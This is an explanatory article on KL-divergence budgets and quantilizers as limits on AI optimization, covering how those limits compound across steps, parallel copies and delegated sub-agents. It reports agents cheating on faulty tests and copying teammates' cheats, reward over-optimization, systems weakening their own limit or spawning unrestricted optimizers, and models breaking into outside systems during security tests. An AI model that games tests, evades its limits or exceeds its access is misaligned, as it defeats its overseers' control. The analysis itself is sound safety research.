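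This makes the limit as good as one measured from the people themselves, but no better. An action that people take one time in a million could still reach a probability of 76 percent under a limit of 10 nats. The limit completely rules out only actions that people never take.

A limit based on human behaviour may also rule out much of what people want from a capable system. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow "decently-superhuman" performance but not the best possible. In a forum discussion of their paper, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do something people can't do. Another replies that if past rewards are a good enough guide to new situations, then past behaviour probably is too. The first commenter doubts this, because people can recognize that a cure for malaria is good even if every step towards it is something they would never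 have done. The first commenter seems right, which means that the limit restricts a capable system most on the tasks where it would be most useful.

### How much help would it need?

In a toy test by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, an imitator recommended restaurants to a travel agency's three fussy clients, who would quit if it became clear that the recommendations didn't follow their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million hypotheses. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

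The proven bound is far weaker. It limits the expected sum, over all time, of the cubed probabilities of asking for help, so requests become rarer but might never stop. For the toy test, with equal starting weights, that limit is about 2 × 10^50. The developer also has to choose α without knowing the truth's starting weight, and the guarantee holds only if the truth is on the list. Nobody has a practical way to run the imitator at the scale of a language model.

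Researchers argued about the number of requests for help when Cohen announced the method in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined many bad hypotheses that each predict people perfectly until a chosen moment and then propose the same catastrophe. If the moments are spread out, the imitator may have to ask for help at each one. The number of requests could then grow in proportion to the ratio of the bad hypotheses' weight to the true one's. If the true hypothesis takes 100 more bits to describe than the bad ones, that ratio is about 10^30.

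Cohen expected the true hypothesis to be the shorter one, because a treacherous program has to compute both what people would do and when to deviate. Christiano replied that a program containing another program isn't always longer than the one it contains. For instance, the shortest description of a person might be a program that generates another program and runs it. Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, sketched a rule under which the imitator acts without asking for help only when one answer leads by more than the total weight of all the bad hypotheses. Christiano agreed that this settled the number of requests for help when the people being imitated behave deterministically, provided the ratio of weights is manageable, but he thought it might well not be. He also asked whether waiting for help is always safe, since many systems might stop at the same moment.

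### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Ebtekar and Cohen use the argument about unprecedented events to make an agent cautious. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its starting beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. When a simple event happens for the first time, the agent can't rule out that every later reward will be −L, so its expected reward drops. If it drops below a fixed threshold, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor, which may be a person or another AI system.

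Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimization never triggers a given simple event before a mentor does. The agent also does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at all but a shrinking fraction of steps. Unlike a KL budget, this method lets the agent maximize freely in familiar circumstances. But each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L required, and the bound on how often the agent hands over control for safety grows in proportion to L. The method blocks good surprises as well as bad ones, and no computer can run it exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

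A more practical approach is to compare several existing models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a system that draws an answer from one of several models at random, then compares the probabilities the models assign to that answer to decide whether to accept it. If it accepts nothing after a set number of tries, it gives no answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method so that it always answers, and tries to identify and exclude unsafe models. Always answering is more convenient, but it removes the option of stopping when the models disagree, and that option is what protects the pessimistic imitator. Models trained on similar text may also share the same mistakes. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a group of models where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant hypothesis.

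## Does the limit hold over long tasks, many copies and delegated work?

A limit on each step restricts the whole task much less, because the increases allowed at each step multiply. If a system may make each of two choices eight times as likely as the reference would, it may make the pair 64 times as likely. The same multiplication can happen when copies of a system work together, or when one system starts another. How strict a relative limit is therefore depends on what the developer counts as a single action.

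### How limits on single steps compound

Taylor's example uses two unconnected games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. The reference policy names numbers at random. A quantilizer that picks from the top 12.5 percent in each game always names two numbers above 0.875, which the reference does on average once in 64 tries. If all the hidden harm occurs when both numbers are that high, the quantilizer's expected harm is 64 times the reference's.

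The quantilizer could instead rank pairs of numbers by their total and pick from the top 12.5 percent, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. By the theorem for single decisions, its expected harm is then at most 8 times the reference's. It also scores less, averaging 1.67 compared with 1.875 when it quantilizes each game separately. But quantilizing each game separately uses the extra risk poorly, because picking from the top 1/64 of pairs has the same limit of 64 times the reference's expected harm and averages slightly more, 1.882.

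A quantilizer that uses fraction q at each of T steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to (1/q)^T times as likely as it was under the reference. The last column below gives the fraction needed at each step to keep this factor to at most 100 over the whole task.

| Steps | Factor permitted with q = 1/2 at each step | q at each step for a total factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
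| 2 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | 0.995 |

With 20 steps, the system can discard only the worst-scoring fifth of its options at each step. With 1,000 steps, it can discard only about one option in 200 at each step, which is hardly any optimization.

KL divergences add up instead of multiplying, but the effect is the same because they are logarithms. Even an allowance of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10,000 nats over a million tokens, which would let a policy guarantee any event with a reference probability above about one in 10^4,343.

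Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, find similar growth when they examine whether a training update that appears to raise reward actually does. For a text of 4,096 tokens and a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at each token, the classical bound on the error is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. Their own bounds reduce this to 8.2, or 4.1 with some extra information. These bounds depend on the divergence between the policy that generated the training samples and the updated policy, so they apply to errors in training, not to harm measured from a fixed reference. In both cases, small changes accumulate because early choices alter the situations in which later ones are made.

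A small total KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small departure from the reference in every situation, either. Li and colleagues prove this with a policy that departs only in a situation that almost never arises. For example, suppose an invoice in a foreign currency arrives on one morning in 10,000, and on those mornings the reference deletes the backups one time in 10,000. A policy that always deletes them on those mornings, and otherwise copies the reference, has a KL divergence of 0.0009 nats per morning. A likelihood-ratio cap of 100 would hold deletion on those mornings to 1 percent, because the cap applies to each situation separately.

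### Harm that lies only in the pattern

Multiplying the factor of 1/q across steps gives the worst case. If each step does separate harm, the total expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference's, however many steps there are. Deleting the backups is an example, because it does its damage on whichever morning it happens. Taylor calls such costs additive and shows that repeated quantilization is acceptable if all costs are additive, but also gives an example where assuming this is dangerous.

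In the example, an AI system trades one share every minute, and the reference policy buys or sells with equal probability. Unknown to the developers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. The system could choose its purchases and sales to spell out the code of a dangerous AI. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the reference, so a developer who assumed that total harm is the sum of the harm from each trade would conclude that the system was at most twice as harmful as the reference. But the whole sequence of trades is 2^1,000,000 times as likely as under the reference.

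Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade independently wouldn't produce this result, and thinks independent quantilization is usually safe. That seems right for shares, because the profit on a single trade doesn't favour the dangerous code. It is less reassuring when the proxy favours the same direction at every step. Suppose the firm keeps 20 days of backups, and each morning an administrator is equally likely to shorten this by a day or leave it alone. Administrators would make 20 cuts in a row about one time in a million. Every cut saves money, so a quantilizer with q = 1/2 cuts every morning and has no backups left after 20 days.

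A real administrator would probably notice when only two days of backups remained, and would almost never cut further. The limit would then work again at the last few steps, when it is most needed. So limits on single steps are much safer when the reference policy's choices take into account the accumulated effect of earlier steps.

The more thorough solution is to apply the limit to the whole task. Carey did this in the game experiments by treating an entire policy as one action and adding up its score over an episode. But unlike a game of pinball, a firm's need to cut its bills has no end point. If the firm treats each month as a separate task with a cap of 100, harm that depends on a pattern across 12 months can become 10^24 times as likely. Quantilizing over long tasks is also demanding, because picking from the top 1 percent of possible plans for a month requires about 100 complete plans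 and a way to predict how each would turn out.

### Kosoy's quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy found an intermediate option, which limits how often the system reaches each state of the world. The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the world is in one of a fixed list of states and the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the backup example, the state could be the number of days of backups left.

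Kosoy replaces the hidden cost of an action with an unknown penalty for being in a state. The penalties are never negative, and the reference's expected penalty is at most 1. The agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result whatever the penalties are. In the worst case, all the harm lies in the one state whose visits have increased most compared with the reference, so the agent should maximize:

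average reward − η · max over states s of [Z_π(s) / Z_ρ(s)]

Here Z_π(s) is the share of time that policy π spends in state s, Z_ρ(s) is the reference's share, and η sets the weight given to hidden harm. Later times can count for less. Kosoy calls the resulting policy quantilal.

Limiting how often a policy visits each state, relative to the reference, addresses the gradual loss of backups. Over 20 mornings, the reference reaches "no backups left" in about one run in a million. A policy that visits no state more than 100 times as often as the reference reaches it in at most about one run in 10,000, even if each cut looks harmless.

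Kosoy also proves that the best policy of this kind needs only the current state and the time, and that a computer can find it in a reasonable time, roughly as easily as an ordinary optimal policy. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to make some choices at random.

The method requires the total harm to be a sum of penalties for individual states. In the share-trading example, a developer who recorded only the current price would miss the danger, because the harm depends on the contents of the file. Adding the file to the state fixes this in principle, but it creates 2^1,000,000 possible states, so even an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states would be too slow. The developer also has to know how actions lead from one state to another. Kosoy left the case where the agent must learn this for later work.

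### Many copies at once

Copies working in parallel raise the same problem as steps in sequence. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, reports that Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 steps. Its successor, K2.6, extends this to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. If each of 300 sub-agents may depart from the reference by 1 nat, the group may depart by 300 nats in total.

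Copies can also do harm together that none of them could do alone. Suppose 300 copies each manage one customer of the same computing supplier and choose an hour of the day for large file transfers. The reference picks an hour at random. A copy that always picks 3 a.m. because that hour is cheapest is only 24 times as likely as the reference to choose it. But if all 300 do so, they may bring down the supplier's network, which 300 copies of the reference would essentially never do. Because the copies share a proxy, they can all choose the same hour without communicating.

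When copies communicate, their messages can change how the reference would behave. A relative limit compares what the new policy and the reference would do in the same situation, which includes whatever other copies have written. If another copy's bad example would lead the reference to misbehave, the new policy can misbehave too while hardly departing from the reference.

In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid (2026) measured how strongly such examples can influence agents (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to satisfy particular ones, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates'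 earlier code. In most experiments, this record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one.

Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. Seven percent of its agents cheated when working alone. The table gives the rates in several team conditions. The last column gives the divergence a new policy would need to cheat every time if this model were the reference.

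| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated | Nats needed to cheat every time |
|---|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% | 3.2 |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% | 1.6 |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% | 1.1 |
| An accepted cheat, then a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% | 0.4 |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% | 0.2 |
| An accepted cheat | 94% | 0.06 |

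The first cheat therefore uses a substantial part of a small budget, and later ones use almost none. If 100 copies worked in turn and these rates held throughout, making all of them cheat would take 3.2 nats for the first and about 6 for the other 99 combined. So even a single budget of 10 nats for the whole team wouldn't prevent it. If the copies worked alone, where only 7 percent cheat, making all of them cheat would take about 270 nats.

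A team made up of copies of the reference would be unsafe too. If each of 100 copies has a 4 percent chance of cheating after seeing only honest work, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one will, and the others may then follow. A developer who had tested only a single copy would badly underestimate the harm that the limit multiplies.

Cheating also spread through 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But on the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates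 were 39 and 32 percent. Starting copies afresh may therefore restore much of a limit's force, though it loses useful context.

Vaid didn't test a relative limit. The agents were released models with fixed weights, and nobody measured their departure from a reference or trained them under a KL budget. A pretrained reference might respond more or less strongly to a colleague's cheat. Most experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

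The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. If the reference behaved like that, joining in the cheating would still be a large departure from it. The budget argument therefore depends on how the reference behaves when it sees others cheat, which a developer can test before using it.

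Another option is to measure departures from what the reference policy would do if it had not seen other agents' work. Copying a cheat would then use as much of the budget as inventing one. But copying a good idea would also use as much as inventing it, which would limit how much the agents could learn from one another, and that learning is the main reason to use a team.

### Handing work to another AI system

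A system under a relative limit could also start another system without that limit. *Mild optimization* discusses this problem for satisficers, which accept any plan that meets a set standard. If the standard is a 95 percent chance of success, building a maximizer to do the job also meets it. The entry describes quantilizers as progress on this problem, because a quantilizer would not as readily rewrite itself as a maximizer or build a more powerful optimizer.

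This is true if the reference is a human administrator. If the administrator would set up an unrestricted optimizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000. But this protection depends entirely on the reference rarely doing it, and some recent models routinely start other AI systems. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines creating a sub-agent as one of the ordinary actions of an orchestrator, the model in charge of a group. The orchestrator also chooses the sub-agent's role, tools and underlying model.

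Suppose the reference model starts a sub-agent on half of all mornings, and one in 50 of these sub-agents is a maximizer told to find the lowest possible bill by any means. If the 1 percent of mornings with a maximizer save the most money, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will start one every day. Taylor's theorem still limits the quantilizer's expected harm to 100 times the reference's, but the reference's expected harm now includes everything its maximizers do. Favoring actions the reference commonly takes therefore no longer keeps the quantilizer from building maximizers.

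If every sub-agent is a quantilizer, the factors multiply again. *Recursive Quantilizers II* considers a chain where each round of quantilization selects the systems that supply the next round's reference policy and score. If the first reference has a one in a million chance of catastrophe and q is 0.01, the bound reaches 100 percent after three rounds. The post suggests that each round might get better at recognizing catastrophes, so the added risks would shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay negligible. But it isn't clear how to show that the improvement would be large enough, and a bad score chosen in one round can corrupt all the later ones.

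A developer might also fail to count the sub-agents' actions toward the limit. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training only the orchestrator, with the sub-agents frozen and their actions left out of the training objective. A KL penalty on the orchestrator's tokens would cover its instructions to the sub-agents but not their work. This omission is harmless if the sub-agents are unchanged copies of the reference, because they act as the reference would if given the same instructions. It matters if a sub-agent is a different model or a search program that always returns the highest-scoring plan.

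Kimi's orchestrator starts sub-agents but doesn't train them. A reference model used for machine-learning research would train new models as part of its normal work, and those models might have no limit at all. If q is a number in a settings file, a system can also weaken its own limit with one small edit, and a reference model that writes software edits settings files regularly. Taylor et al. observe that mild optimization would be much simpler if a system had no incentive to modify itself or outsource its computation, since developers could then tune its abilities to be just good enough for the task.

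*Mild optimization* recommends counting the optimization done by anything an AI creates against the AI's allowance, and suggests that building another equally mild system could be acceptable. Under a KL budget, the orchestrator and all its sub-agents would share one total. The developer would need every model's action probabilities and a suitable reference for each model, but many outside services reveal only their outputs. Ordinary planning software would need a separate rule, because it maximizes by design and administrators use it every day.

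## How much can be reached by small departures from today's models?

There is fairly good experimental evidence that a departure of a few nats can turn a model that occasionally succeeds at a task into one that usually does. It is less clear whether a fixed limit on KL divergence permits more harm as the reference improves. The experiments that compare models of different sizes mostly measure the quality of text or code, and their results are mixed.

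### Do larger policies over-optimize more?

The standard experiment on over-optimization is from 2022. Having people judge every output would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They optimized GPT-3 models against these smaller models, called proxies, and tracked the true reward.

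It rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these curves to the change in true reward:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and a larger β means that errors in the proxy do more damage. The formulas imply that the gain peaks at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence with best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats.

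Their comparison of policy sizes is the most direct evidence on whether better references are riskier. If a more capable policy were better at finding a proxy's flaws, its true reward should peak at a smaller KL divergence. They optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and both the divergence at which true reward peaked and the gap between proxy score and true reward were almost the same for the two policies. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimization. A second proxy, 250 times as large, gave similar results.

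This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but it covers only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues suggest that the larger policy may just have been a more accurate model of the people whose demonstrations it learned from. They add that neither policy was capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, and warn that the curves may no longer hold for policies that can.

Later experiments are mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Under the same penalty, the smallest model moved much further from the reference and got worse almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to over-optimization. However,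 these methods train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, so the policy in effect serves as its own proxy. A larger policy therefore also comes with a better proxy, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did keep the proxy fixed. They trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using a judge with 4 billion parameters, and measured quality with a judge eight times as large. When the small judge gave only a verdict, larger policies did better. When it reasoned before giving its verdict, the largest policy reached the highest peak but started to decline much earlier:

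| Policy size (parameters) | Training step at which quality peaked, out of about 460 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | near the end |
| 4 billion | about 320 |
| 8 billion | about 130 |

We would expect this if more capable policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner. But the comparison is by training step, not by KL divergence, and a larger policy might move further with each step, although in Gao and colleagues' experiment the larger policy had moved less after the same number of steps. The quality measure is also doubtful, because it gave a high score to a run in which 94 percent of the stories began with the same line.

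*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the newest replication of the Gao curves, keeps the reference fixed, so it doesn't test the effect of policy size. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the proxy's training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Doubling the comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.69 nats of extra budget. So a budget can be too loose because the proxy learned from too few comparisons, however good the reference is.

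Making the penalty stronger doesn't seem to help much either. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty worked like stopping training early, because the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that, for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, policies trained with penalty weights from zero to 0.1 all exploited the judge to a similar degree.

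### Do more capable models cheat more?

Another group of studies measures how often models exploit a flawed score, without controlling for KL divergence. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden tests of the same specification. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. Every model scored lower on the hidden tests, and the drop was much larger for weaker models. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, but a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a better reward and clean data still had a hacking rate of 11.9 percent.

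*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold instead. In its environment, visible hacking appeared only in models large enough that direct probing showed they had learned how to exploit the scoring. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from three families, hacked 45 to 50 percent of the time. These results are compatible with the SpecBench trend if weak models can't find exploits, stronger models can find them and still need them, and the strongest can do the task properly. This explanation is a guess, and the tasks in the two studies were very different.

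A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such rates, because the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture. It cites a more informative comparison within one family, on a benchmark of tool use. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6 percent of cases, and R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. A rise of that size requires a KL divergence of only about 0.3 nats, by the two-outcome formula. The actual divergence between the two models is probably far larger, since training changed much else, but even a KL budget of 1 nat wouldn't rule out such an increase.

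No published study appears to measure real-world harm at a fixed KL divergence across several generations of models. Such a study would have to give each generation the same KL budget and the same access to a realistic system, then record the resulting damage. The available evidence is indirect and comes mainly from how rare various outputs are under existing models.

### Coverage, measured in nats

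If a reference policy produces a good enough output with probability p, it takes 1/p samples on average to get one. This number is the reference's coverage of the task, and a smaller number means better coverage. Making such an output certain takes ln(1/p) nats, so a task that needs ten times as many samples takes about 2.3 more nats.

Researchers use "coverage" in slightly different ways. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) define a coverage coefficient as the largest factor by which the ideal policy makes any answer likelier than the reference does. They interpret it as the number of answers one must draw before a good one turns up by chance. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this factor across answers, so it can't exceed the logarithm of the coefficient. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues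 (2024) use coverage to mean the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts.

The next table gives some of these shares, with newer results from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Lite is a set of real bugs in software projects. The last column uses the best-of-n formula to give the largest possible KL divergence for a system that draws that many samples and returns one that passes.

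| Model and test | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once | Attempts | KL divergence, at most (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 | 8.2 |
| Pythia-160M, school mathematics contests | 0.27% | 57% | 10,000 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% | 250 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5, FrontierMath | 29% | 46% | 32 | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT Agent, FrontierMath | 27% | 49% | 16 | 1.8 |

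All of these fit within a budget of 10 nats. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, almost never solves contest problems, but a policy within 8.2 nats of it could solve more than half of them.

To get these gains, a system must be able to tell which of its attempts succeeded. Tests do this for software, and proof checkers do it for formal mathematics. Brown and colleagues found that drawing more samples hardly helped where no such check was available. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 98.4 percent of its mathematics problems, but the usual selection methods led to a correct final answer only about 41 percent of the time. A system can sometimes check whether a harmful plan worked, too. If the bill-cutting system tries to get free computing, for example, the next invoice shows whether it succeeded.

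### How many nats is a better model worth?

Brown and colleagues plotted the share of problems solved against the logarithm of the number of attempts. The curves for models from the same family had much the same shape but were shifted sideways, and the shift can be measured in nats. If a small model needs 100 attempts to match a single attempt by a larger one, the larger model is equivalent to about 4.6 nats (ln 100) of selection on that task. A developer who upgrades without changing the budget has in effect added 4.6 nats to it.

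Sometimes the shift needed to match a stronger model is small. On SWE-bench Lite, at least one of five attempts by DeepSeek's model succeeded on 29.6 percent of the problems. Single attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading models at the time, solved 24.0 and 26.7 percent. Picking the best of five attempts shifts a model's output distribution by at most 0.8 nats, so DeepSeek's model needed no more than that to match their scores on this test.

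The shift on FrontierMath is much larger. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on it 32 times. Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer solved problems than the last, and Epoch AI estimated that the total would level off below 50 percent. Adding all its recorded runs of other models brought the total to 57 percent, with an estimated ceiling of 70 percent. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points...*. If GPT-5 solves a problem less than once in 132 attempts and a newer model solves it every time, the upgrade has replaced at least 4.9 nats of selection on that problem.

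The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the test in between. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board. Faulty problems, which no number of attempts could solve, may therefore explain some of GPT-5's apparent ceiling. But the jump on the hardest tier is too large for this to be the main explanation. The Decoder reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, scored below 10 percent on that tier in early 2026, and Fable 5 scored 88 percent.

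Coverage also depends on a model's tools. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other model in the 2025 collection had solved, and it was the only one that could search the web. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a new problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. A developer who gives a model web access can therefore make new outcomes reachable without changing the policy or using any of the KL budget.

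### Rare is not the same as out of reach

Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems it had failed 32 times, and GPT-5 solved none of them. By the statistical rule used earlier for rare disasters, 132 failures on a problem show with 95 percent confidence that GPT-5 solves it less than about 2.3 percent of the time. Making a solution certain would then take at least 3.8 nats, so the amount needed could still be well under 10.

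In a footnote, Epoch AI considers a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve it about once in 1,024 tries, so it would probably fail all 132 attempts. But a policy that always solves it is only 6.9 nats from the model.

Extrapolating from a few attempts is also risky because models with the same score can gain different amounts from more attempts. Suppose two models each solve half of a test's problems in one attempt. If one has an even chance on every problem, it would solve nearly all of them within ten attempts. If the other always solves the same half and never the rest, more attempts wouldn't help. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows more generally that, even with an unlimited number of problems, results from a fixed number of attempts at each don't determine how many the model would solve with more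 attempts.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains why more sampling so often seems to stop helping. When problems vary widely in difficulty, the share still unsolved falls as a power of the number of attempts, so each halving of that share requires multiplying the attempts by the same factor, say four. The number of attempts soon becomes impractical, but each fourfold increase adds only about 1.4 nats of KL divergence. Developers who judge what a model can reach by how much sampling is practical may therefore badly underestimate what a KL budget permits. Some problems remain unsolved at any number of attempts, which the paper attributes to the model's own limits.

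### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. If it only makes the model more reliable, much of what a trained model can do lies within a few nats of its base model, and a KL limit of ordinary size would not prevent it.

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds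 of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

A base model might reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

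On problems like these, 128 attempts correspond to at most 3.9 nats, and 1,024 attempts to at most 5.9. The trained models may have moved further, since training also changes style and format, but they wouldn't have needed to. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du roughly matched the results of reinforcement learning without further training, by changing only how they sampled from base models.

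One reply to Yue and colleagues is *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). Its method finds problems at the edge of what the base model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised the share of problems that Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models solved, both in one attempt and within 256. So the pattern Yue and colleagues found doesn't hold for all reinforcement learning. But the result contradicts them less than the paper's title suggests, because the teacher supplies part of the new knowledge, and Yue and colleagues also found that learning from a stronger model's outputs can expand what a model solves.

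Neither side has shown that the base model gave the new solutions zero probability. A solution that a base model writes once in a million attempts will look like a new ability in a test with 256 attempts, but a model that always writes it is only 13.8 nats from the base model. So whether training "adds" an ability depends partly on how rare the ability was before.

Theory helps explain why ordinary reinforcement learning mostly works with behaviours the model already shows fairly often. Foster and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that any training method that learns by drawing samples needs a number of samples roughly equal to the coverage coefficient, unless the KL penalty is strong enough to make the problem easier. Training can't find a behaviour that the model shows once in a billion attempts without drawing a very large number of samples.

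They also show that, under further assumptions, exploring step by step can be much faster. In the ten-step example, a system that could check each step would need about 20 attempts at single steps instead of 1,024 attempts at the whole problem. The KL divergence is 6.9 nats either way. Better feedback can therefore make a distant behaviour easy to find without reducing its KL divergence, so a developer can't rely on the difficulty of the search, in place of a limit, to keep a system from reaching that behaviour.

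The most useful conclusion from this dispute for judging risk is that a better base model matters a great deal. This fits the earlier argument that a stronger reference needs less selection to produce a sound harmful plan. But the experiments only cover mathematics, code and questions about images, so applying them to harm is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

### How far is unsafe behaviour from safe behaviour?

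*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's output. The model learns to open with a refusal, but its probabilities for later tokens stay close to what they were before the training.

This suggests that few nats may separate a safe model from an unsafe one. Suppose a safety-trained model begins to answer a harmful request with compliance one time in 1,000, and then continues as it would have without the training. A policy that always complies is then 6.9 nats away, however long the answer is. If the training had instead halved the probability of the harmful continuation at every token, the distance would be about 69 nats for a 100-token answer.

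Two generations of a model could be equally reluctant, and so equally far from complying, but the newer one would give more capable help.

Developers can estimate how rare such outputs are without waiting to see them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to do this from the riskiest queries in a small test, since the chance of a bad output from the worst query grows predictably with the number of queries. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten, or 2.3 nats. That is accurate enough to show that a 10-nat budget is too loose, but a tenfold error in the estimated probability causes a tenfold error in the estimate of how much harm a likelihood-ratio cap allows.

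### What models have already done in real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The models were told to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompts said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In each of the seven runs involved, one copy of a model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours, and nobody had drawn many attempts and picked the most effective.

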